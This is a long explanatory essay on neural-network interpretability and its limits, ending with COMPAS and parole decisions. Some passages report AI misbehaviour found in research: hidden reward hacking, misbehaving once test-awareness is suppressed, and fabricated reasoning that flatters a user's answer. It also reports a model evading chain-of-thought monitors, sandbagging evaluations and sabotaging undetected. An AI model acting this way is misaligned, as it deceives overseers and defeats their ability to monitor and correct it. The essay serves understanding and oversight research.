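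One attempt to explain a refusal failed. A user had hidden a request for weapon instructions in the first letters of a phrase, and the model began to comply, then refused after finishing its first sentence. Features marking a new sentence seemed to set off the refusal. Switching these features off made the model keep complying when attention was free to change, but mostly made it refuse more directly when attention was held fixed. An essential part of the mechanism must have run through attention, where the graph can't show it.

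The successes count against the strongest form of Fazi's claim, since "Texas" and "ends in 5" are human concepts and changing them in the model changes the output as a human would expect. They show less about how much of the model such concepts cover. The method picks out whatever has a readable label and puts the rest into error nodes, so it would produce nameable features even if those features accounted for little of the model's computation.

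### A simpler tool does better

A team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the method had practical uses. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested it on detecting harmful intent, meaning that a user wants a model's help with something dangerous. They expected the autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less easily misled by accidental patterns in its training data.

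The researchers compared detectors built from dictionary features with an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts to a model called Gemma 2, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, some of which used new jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on one dictionary feature couldn't fit its training examples. One based on about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Giving the autoencoder extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

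Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. They couldn't tell whether it had missed a concept the model uses, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe combines many other concepts.

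The dictionaries did help with one job, finding irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector might have learned these differences instead of harmfulness. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods, both on tasks of this sort and on detecting concepts.

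However, a detector is not an explanation, and the couplet experiment shows how a dictionary can reveal something nobody had thought to probe for. The lost information is a more worrying result for circuit tracing, whose replacement model depends on the same kind of dictionary. Smith and colleagues doubt that this family of methods will transform the field soon.

### Useful tools or full understanding

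By late 2025 the DeepMind team had stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Its leader, Neel Nanda, who had worked out how the small network does modular addition, explained the change in a talk (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the reasons more fully. Dictionaries leave large errors that show no sign of going away. Models also *self-repair*: when researchers remove one component, others compensate, so the test understates what the component did. Existing methods also work poorly on the behaviour that matters most now, which involves long written reasoning and the use of other software.

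The team also thought it had been fooling itself when, for months, it improved how accurately its dictionaries reconstructed activations without learning whether the dictionaries were useful. It now starts with a concrete task on which a method can fail, and tries the simplest methods first.

Its best example comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. A team there took the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts to get a pattern for "this is a test", then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have worked on for years, did no better than this method.

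*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still recommends dictionaries for discovering things that nobody has thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues describe such a case in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of its automatic training grader and not to reveal that it did so. One feature represented those biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations the team tried, but in only 1 of 100 when the same words weren't formatted as a conversation. Suppressing features like this one cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme about its own poem from about 48% to 12%.

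Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks full understanding is worth pursuing because some hypotheses are very hard to tell apart by watching behaviour, such as whether a well-behaved model is only pretending. He compares it to using a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program, instead of guessing from its output. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Future models may be very different, and a fix that nobody understands could fail without warning.

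One reader replied that the goal is unattainable because the world is very detailed and a model inherits much of that detail. Lillicrap and Kording make the same argument, but the reader extended it to a person who has plenty of time and only one question to answer about the model. To be certain of her answer, she would still have to rule out any structure elsewhere in the network that would invalidate it. The reader couldn't see how her work would differ from the pragmatic kind if she settled for an answer that was probably right.

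Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method scores exactly zero by the strictest measures anyone has thought of. He takes the zero to mean that there is plenty of room to measure progress. The reader's point about certainty seems right, but it doesn't make the two programmes the same. The subtraction that stopped Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests was useful, but it didn't show how the model recognised them. Anyone who has to explain a decision, and not just change it, needs to know how the model reached it.

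### Models trained with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) avoids some of the difficulty by changing how the model is trained. In an ordinary transformer, a weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each. Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to stay at zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections and an investigator has far fewer paths to follow.

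Researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task. The circuits left in the sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those left in the dense one. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, the model did the task much worse. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, though a more accurate circuit needed more connections.

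Gao compares this with a well-known 2022 analysis of an ordinary language model. In that analysis, the circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention components with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and didn't cover the other half of the network's machinery. His team explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and he says a day's work is often enough to understand such a circuit fully. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team made a new model that was easier to read instead of explaining an existing one.

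He also reports that neurons and connections picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. A follow-up in July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, is more encouraging on this point. It examined single weights in a sparse model trained on computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary model included for comparison. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models.

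*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* finds no sign that such training will become efficient enough for the most capable models, and Gao accepts that his approach can't scale to them by itself. He hopes instead for a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first and smallest GPT model, from which researchers might learn what to look for in larger models. ARC has a similar hope for its AlgZoo networks. Gao's team has also trained sparse models together with *bridges*, simple conversions between a sparse model's activations and those of an existing dense model. Researchers might then be able to use the sparse model to explain a small part of what the dense one does.

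### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes its dictionary from the model's own vocabulary. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of the model writing each token, either next or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts. To read a set of activations, they then calculated, in outline:

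score of a word = sum of (activation × its average effect on that word)

The highest-scoring words are those the model tends to output when it has such activations. Mathematicians call a table of effects like this a Jacobian, so the team named its method the *Jacobian lens*.

The lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scored highly in the middle layers. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with such a hidden step, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

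Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers' patterns, to check whether the "spider" pattern might contain a trace of "8" that altered the answer directly. Exchanging the animals' patterns took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than exchanging the answers' patterns, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had an answer.

They also tested whether different parts of the model can use the same pattern. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent accordingly. Across 16 kinds of question, however, the exchange worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for numbers.

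These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations at any layer, yet they have most of the effect on this kind of reasoning. The researchers found each hidden step with an ordinary probe, then split the result into the part that the lens can express and the part it can't. Exchanging the first part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while exchanging the second changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering through the lens patterns.

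The other nine-tenths also affects what the model writes. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, it answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between what people can consciously report and what their brains do automatically. They took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience, where Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop it. Both were among the experts who wrote commentaries at Anthropic's invitation. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

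The result is encouraging for explanation because people may be able to follow much of a model's reasoning if its steps pass through patterns that correspond to words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism depends on people being able to do this. But the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it does not capture the automatic processing. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face site, reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

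### When the model explains itself

People can ask a language model, unlike a chess network, to explain its answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as schools teach. The graph for the same conversation showed the two parallel calculations instead. The model had given a plausible account of how someone might do the sum, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave plausible reasons for their choice of stockings.

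Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its ability to add came from the adjustment of its weights. Its explanations therefore need not match how it adds.

Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. Since each new token depends on the earlier ones, these written steps may be part of the computation, whereas an explanation given after the answer can't have influenced it. Lindsey's team used graphs to compare three examples. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would start with the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did compute this. The other two questions involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation.

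In the last example, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. (With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755.) To a reader, the steps looked like a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new one. In the square root example, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

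The researchers chose these three prompts because they had a good idea of what they would find, so the results don't show how often written reasoning is unfaithful. The graphs also couldn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention. But changing the hint requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone who doubts a stated reason can try a similar test.

Gurnee and colleagues tested introspection more directly. They told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they began its answer with a claim to have found one, its most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already detected while the model was reading the question. They then added the pattern for another word, such as "lightning", to the activations for the question. The model named the added word in most trials, and "lightning"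 didn't appear earlier in its reply. So the model's report depended on its internal state. However, if the answer already began with a claim of detection, the experiment tests only whether the model can identify a thought, not whether it can notice one.

Another of their experiments shows how an accurate report can fail to explain behaviour. They gave the model text broken into lines of roughly equal length. The model continued the text with line breaks in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long the lines were, the lens showed numbers and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. The model had the information about length both times, but the process that produced its answer played no part in where it broke the lines.

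This may be why Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition wrongly. In another test, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5 as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results without access to the method that produced them. Nobody has tested this on 36 + 59, and the two cases involve different models.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

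Developers also check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, often using a second model to read it. The reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful for this purpose, because a chain of thought can leave out most of the computation and still reveal that a model is planning to cheat. A 2025 paper, with several OpenAI researchers among its authors, called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

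On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed, and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The model's safety documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out certain kinds of sabotage undetected.

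OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of *steganography* (secret reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text), so it thinks evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible if harder tasks force a model to write down its steps. But the spider and arithmetic examples show that models can complete some steps without writing anything, and nobody has established how many steps they can chain together this way.

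OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. One candidate is the Jacobian lens, which picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests when a model had detected that the situation wasn't real. Suppressing those patterns sometimes brought out otherwise hidden bad behaviour. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their own method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would miss a problem.

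## What mathematical results say about the limits of explanation

When a method fails to explain a network, a better one might still succeed. Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that people can't understand a particular network. Such a proof would end the search for a better method, but nobody has found one for a network that ordinary training produced. Several theorems do show limits on what explanations can achieve, but each relies on its own definition of an explanation, and some of those definitions differ greatly from the kind of explanation the prisoner wants.

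### Finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied explanations in the form of circuits. In the basic version, the task is to find the smallest set of units that still gives the network's answer without the others. They proved that many versions of this task are intractable, meaning that in the worst case the time needed grows so fast with the size of the network that no computer could finish the task for a large one. The proofs assume, as most computer scientists do, that some problems are hard to solve even though a solution is easy to check.

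A network with 30 units has more than a billion possible subsets, and one with 60 has more than 10¹⁸. A method might avoid checking them all, but the proofs rule out a quick method that works for every network. They do this by rewriting a known hard problem as a network. For example, a city may want to keep as few fire stations as possible while leaving every district within reach of one. Nobody knows a quick method that does this for every city. The matching network has a unit for each station and a unit for each district. A district's unit is on if the unit for at least one station within reach is on, and the network outputs yes only if every district's unit is on. The smallest circuit that still outputs yes contains the fewest stations that cover the city, so a quick way to find smallest circuits would also solve the city's problem.

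Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for many versions of the task, no quick method can guarantee finding even a circuit close to the smallest. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, and argued that the task would remain hard even if researchers overcame many of the other obstacles to understanding circuits.

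More modest goals are tractable. One is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works and contains at least one unit it can't work without. Suppose a network has 1,024 units, gives the right answer for one prisoner, and fails to give it with all the units removed. An investigator can put the units in any order and remove the first half. If the network still works, she removes more, and if it doesn't, she puts some back. Each test halves the range she has to search, so after ten tests she has a working circuit that fails when she removes the next unit.

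She could also keep removing units until removing any one more would change the answer. That takes at most about 525,000 tests, which a computer can easily run on a small network. She might still miss a smaller circuit that she could reach only by removing several units at once. The tests also cover only one input. Showing that a circuit matches the network on every possible record is much harder, because 100 yes-or-no facts about a prisoner allow more than 10³⁰ records.

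These results apply to the hardest possible networks, and training isn't designed to produce networks that encode problems such as where to place fire stations. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is also intractable in the worst case. Nanda and colleagues found the clock method by noticing waves in the weights, without testing subsets of units. Other researchers are still looking for reliable automatic methods, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents one that finds circuits with provable guarantees. But no theorem shows that trained networks are easy cases. Even a perfect method for finding the smallest circuit would only produce a list of units, and someone would still have to work out what they compute.

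### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network may also contain several circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well. A small invented example shows how. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units, which replace negative totals with zero as before:

- First unit: the sum of the inputs
- Second unit: the sum of the inputs, minus 1
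- Third unit: the first input minus the second
- Fourth unit: the second input minus the first

The score is half the first unit, minus the second, plus half the third and half the fourth. The network outputs yes if the score is above 0.25.

| Inputs | From the first two units | From the last two units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
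| 1 and 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of units gives the right answer in every case on its own. One investigator could report that the network checks for "at least one, but not both", and another that it checks for "one without the other". Each could support her account by removing the other pair and showing that the network still gives the right answers.

A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. In the first pair, the first unit might represent "how many inputs are 1" or only "at least one input is 1". To test the second interpretation, an investigator could change the unit's value from 2 to 1 when both inputs are 1. The pair's score would fall from 0 to −0.5, but the answer would still be no. Checking only the answer would therefore not rule out either interpretation, but checking the score would distinguish them.

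In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues found that this happens systematically in small trained networks. They defined a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs. Researchers usually either find a circuit first and then interpret it, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that match its steps. The team's networks computed simple logical functions and were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. In a network trained on the same task as the invented one, dozens of different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had hundreds of consistent interpretations on average. When the team started with algorithms instead, they found that several algorithms matched one network, and that one algorithm matched it in several places.

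Larger models raise the same problem. Researchers can get different circuits for one behaviour of a language model by analysing it differently, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits. Researchers also commonly assume that each small part of a circuit performs exactly one operation. This saves a great deal of computation but makes them less likely to notice an algorithm they hadn't thought of in advance.

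Méloux and colleagues suggest two responses. One is to accept several explanations, as long as each lets people predict and control the network. Williams and colleagues would probably accept this, since they think the best way to divide up a network depends on the investigator's purpose. The other is to set stricter requirements for what counts as an explanation. In the invented network, each investigator mistook a real part of the mechanism for all of it. A good account would mention both pairs, because both contribute to the score.

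Some of the surplus explanations may also be due to the simplicity of the tasks. Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so there are few cases that could rule an explanation out. A richer task would eliminate more candidates, but a larger network would also have more of them to begin with. Nobody has been able to list every candidate for a large model, so we don't know which effect is stronger. The problem is serious for someone affected by a decision if the remaining explanations give different grounds for it, because a parole board, for example, could pick the one that sounded fairest.

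### How short an exact explanation can be

Yampolskiy's dilemma is a trade-off between the accuracy of an explanation and its length. Algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of computer programs, makes part of this trade-off precise. Its central quantity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, which the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. That program is very short for a string of zeros, but about as long as the string itself when the string is random.

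Suppose an explanation is a program that predicts a network's output for every possible input. Some shortest program predicts every output correctly, so any shorter explanation must get at least one output wrong. This follows from the definition of "shortest", so it holds for every network.

The limit is weaker than it sounds, because the single wrong entry might be a record that no prisoner will ever have, and the shortest program may be much shorter than the network's list of weights. AlphaZero is an extreme case. ARC points out that a short program containing the rules of the games, the training procedure and the random seed would in principle reproduce the whole network. This description is short and exact, but using it would mean repeating the training, and it doesn't explain any of AlphaZero's moves.

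A counting argument gives a stronger limit, which holds even if explanations may contain some mistakes. If a board records ten yes-or-no facts about each prisoner, there are 1,024 possible records and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for making a yes-or-no decision on each. If an explanation may be wrong about up to ten records, it covers about 2⁷⁸ rules, so almost all rules need an explanation of more than 930 bits. Listing every decision takes only 1,024 bits, so for almost all rules, accepting an error rate of about 1% shortens the explanation by less than 10%.

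As with Yampolskiy's theorem about compression, a limit on almost all rules does not necessarily apply to the rules that training produces. For example, the rule "refuse anyone with at least six of the ten facts against him" fits in one line. To apply the stronger limit to a trained network, someone would have to show that its decisions are nearly as irregular as a random list.

It may be impossible to prove that a large network has no short exact description. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that any consistent system of axioms has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular string has no shorter program. Suppose a system could prove that some string has no program shorter than a billion bits. A short program could then search through all the proofs, find the first one of this kind and print its string. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the proof would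 be wrong. Researchers therefore can't prove that a very large network has no short description if any program that reproduces the network counts as one. They might do better with a definition that limits how long the program may run, but theorems of that sort are notoriously hard to prove.

Kolmogorov complexity also counts randomness as complexity. A network whose weights have just been set at random has no short description, but "the weights are random" covers everything important about it. A related measure, *sophistication*, counts only the length of the structured part of a description and leaves out whatever looks random. By that measure, a good explanation could be much shorter than the network even if nobody could compress the weights. ARC suspects that sophistication, adapted to account for running time, is roughly the right idea, but calls its thoughts on this half-baked.

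### Outrageous coincidences

Cryptographers have also shown, under widely accepted assumptions, that the builder of a network can plant some kinds of behaviour in it that no feasible inspection would detect. ARC's researchers accept that any method that uses only the finished weights can fail on disguised networks. They still think that every surprising behaviour has an explanation, and they have tried to state this as a mathematical conjecture.

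The belief comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that when an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up 10% of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11%, they would assume the excess had a reason, even if they couldn't find a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this idea to *reversible circuits*, which are made of simple logic gates and are not parts of a trained network. No two inputs to a reversible circuit give the same output, so the input can be worked out from the output. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

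If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, this would be extraordinarily unlikely:

- Inputs ending in n zeros: 2²ⁿ, because the other 2n bits can take any values
- Chance that the output for one of them ends in n zeros: 1 in 2ⁿ
- Expected number of such outputs: 2²ⁿ ÷ 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ
- Chance of none at all: about e to the power of −2ⁿ

For n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. For a random circuit, we should expect 1,024 of their outputs to end in ten zeros too, and the chance that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has no such outputs, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones. ARC thinks every circuit with this property has some structure that accounts for it, even if the structure is much harder to see than in this example.

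The conjecture is that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, and accepts or rejects the explanation. For every circuit with the property, the program must accept at least one explanation of manageable length, and for 99% of random circuits it must accept no such explanation. "Fast" and "manageable" mean that the program's running time and the explanation's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

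An explanation here is any string of bits that makes the checker accept, and it need not be a proof. Some circuits leave the first n bits alone and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. For these circuits only 2ⁿ cases matter, so on average one output ends in n zeros, and the chance that none does is about 37%. The checker has to accept those that have the property. If they have no other visible structure, it will also accept many that lack the property.

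The conjecture allows the checker to be wrong on 1% of random circuits. If it allowed no mistakes, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists don't believe this. The checker also couldn't rely on trying some inputs. For n = 100, only about one in 10³⁰ of the relevant inputs to a random circuit would break the pattern, so a test of any practical size would probably miss them all.

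*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post by a LessWrong contributor, examines the 99% figure. With one additional assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself, in which the checker's error rate can be as small as anyone likes, though the checker may become much slower as the rate falls. The contributor leaned towards thinking the conjecture false. Members of ARC replied that they found the stronger version plausible and didn't see why the additional assumption should hold.

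The conjecture may stay unresolved for a long time. The LessWrong contributor points out that disproving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms, because those axioms can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC might still find a checker that appears to work. It says a disproof could make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense.

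### Random networks as a test case

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, but Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) made some progress in connecting the two in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. To calculate how surprising a behaviour is, researchers need a baseline in which different inputs give nearly independent outputs, as they do in random reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson studied when neural networks with random weights also have this property.

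In very wide and deep networks with suitable settings, the outputs provably become nearly independent exactly when the *activation function*, the rule each unit applies to its total, is nonlinear and has an average of zero over bell-curve inputs. The common rule that replaces negative totals with zero does not meet this condition because its average is about 0.4. Subtracting that average from every unit's value makes the rule meet it.

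The effect builds up over the layers. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, Dunbar and Aaronson's formula gives correlations of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 after the next three layers with the common rule, so the network treats the inputs increasingly alike. With the shifted rule, the correlations are 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and they continue towards zero.

They then proposed a new coincidence for these networks, which is that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative. If a network has ten independent outputs, each negative half the time, a single input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making them all negative. A set of a million inputs should contain nearly 1,000 such inputs, so finding none would need an explanation.

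Dunbar and Aaronson think the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models. Their theorem doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true. It also applies only to random weights, and for most activation functions it requires the width to grow exponentially with the number of layers. Training selects weights for their results, so a trained network could have more structure than a random one, or a different kind.

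### Matching what sampling can do

The no-coincidence conjecture requires only that an explanation exists and that a checker accepts it. ARC's *matching sampling principle* also requires the explanation to be useful. In the AlgZoo work on small networks, ARC compared mechanistic estimates with the results of running a network on random inputs. The principle, as the Alignment Research Center states it, is that such an estimate can always do at least as well. For any network design there is an estimation method, and for any choice of weights there is an explanation not much longer than the list of weights. Given that explanation, the method must meet three conditions:

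- It takes about as long as sampling, or less.
- Its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling.
- It is mechanistic, so it never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has.

One of ARC's examples is a function that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose that only the first ten bits affect the output. With an explanation that includes this fact, the estimation method can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average. If the difference instead arises because parts of the function reuse the same inputs, an explanation that describes the reuse may allow the method to estimate the average without running the function at all.

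Knowing a model's structure helps most with estimating the probability of rare events. If a model causes a disaster only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one disaster. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The current version requires the method to handle a large family of questions, one of which is then drawn at random. For a parole network, the questions might be how often it refuses prisoners with each combination of age, offence and district. An explanation of limited length couldn't list all the answers, so it would have to describe something they had in common.

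The principle still isn't a precise mathematical statement, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *Low probability estimation*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that the principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability with a practical measure of success. If the principle holds generally, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

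ARC has proved a version of the principle for wide random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of ARC's method needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies when the required error is small enough. In experiments, the method also worked with the common activation function that replaces negative inputs with zero.

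Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events, using about as much computation as it takes to run the network on 5,695 inputs. With that much computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the true probability is below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that. This could eventually help engineers train a network to avoid failures that never occur in testing.

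The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, but its most detailed version did worse than sampling in networks with eight. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stop being random as the network learns.

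The real test of ARC's approach is whether it works on trained networks. ARC plans to treat their weights as a mixture of structure and randomness, and to record the structure as training adds it. It thinks that watching the training may be the only way to explain networks whose behaviour can't be read from their finished weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, a co-author of Wu's who speaks only for himself, writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

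### Explanations that nobody can read

Even complete success might not help people understand networks. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. The explanation is meant for an algorithm, which would use it to estimate how often the network behaves in a given way. ARC doesn't try to make explanations readable, because it thinks it would be unsafe to assume that people can understand every structure that matters.

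Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory optimism is therefore a separate conjecture from ARC's. They suppose that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour, while ARC supposes only that the behaviour has an explanation. ARC could be right even if many structures in networks are alien concepts in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

An explanation might also exist but take too much computation to find. ARC has a second version of its principle for this problem, in which another program follows the training and builds up the explanation using a similar amount of computation. If that worked, training and explaining a network would together take about twice the computation of training alone. The worst-case results of Adolfi and colleagues don't rule this out, because they concern explaining a finished network without any record of its training.

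ARC has a separate idea for single decisions like the prisoner's, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. If people knew why a network usually does well, they might be able to tell when it had produced a particular output, such as a parole decision, for a different reason. But Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and he doesn't think anyone at ARC can yet explain how it would work.

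## What can be explained to a prisoner refused parole

A prisoner refused parole can do little with an explanation that only an algorithm can use. He needs to check the facts about him, argue that some of them shouldn't count, and find out what would have changed the result. None of this requires a full account of how a network works. Parole boards also rarely use deep networks. Their tools are much simpler than the one in Alexander's story, yet prisoners still struggle to get answers about them.

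### A simple formula that nobody may see

Many American courts and prisons have used COMPAS, a risk assessment developed by a company then called Northpointe. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel, 2016) describes it as a test of 137 questions on topics such as criminal history, employment, social life, drug use and beliefs. It rates a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten.

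Northpointe's guide for practitioners outlines the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five terms: age, age at first arrest, and measures of past violence, of problems with education and work, and of past failures to comply with the authorities. The company keeps the weights secret. With them, anyone could do the final sum in a minute. This secrecy is the first of Burrell's three sources of opacity, and it has nothing to do with scale.

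Secrecy can still prevent a prisoner from challenging a score. In 2016 the New York parole board refused parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported the following year that he had found one wrong answer on his form. He couldn't show the board how much the mistake mattered, because he didn't know how much weight each answer carried.

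The main court ruling on COMPAS concerns sentencing, not parole. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high on all three scales. The trial judge cited the report, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that nobody could verify the score because its workings were a trade secret.

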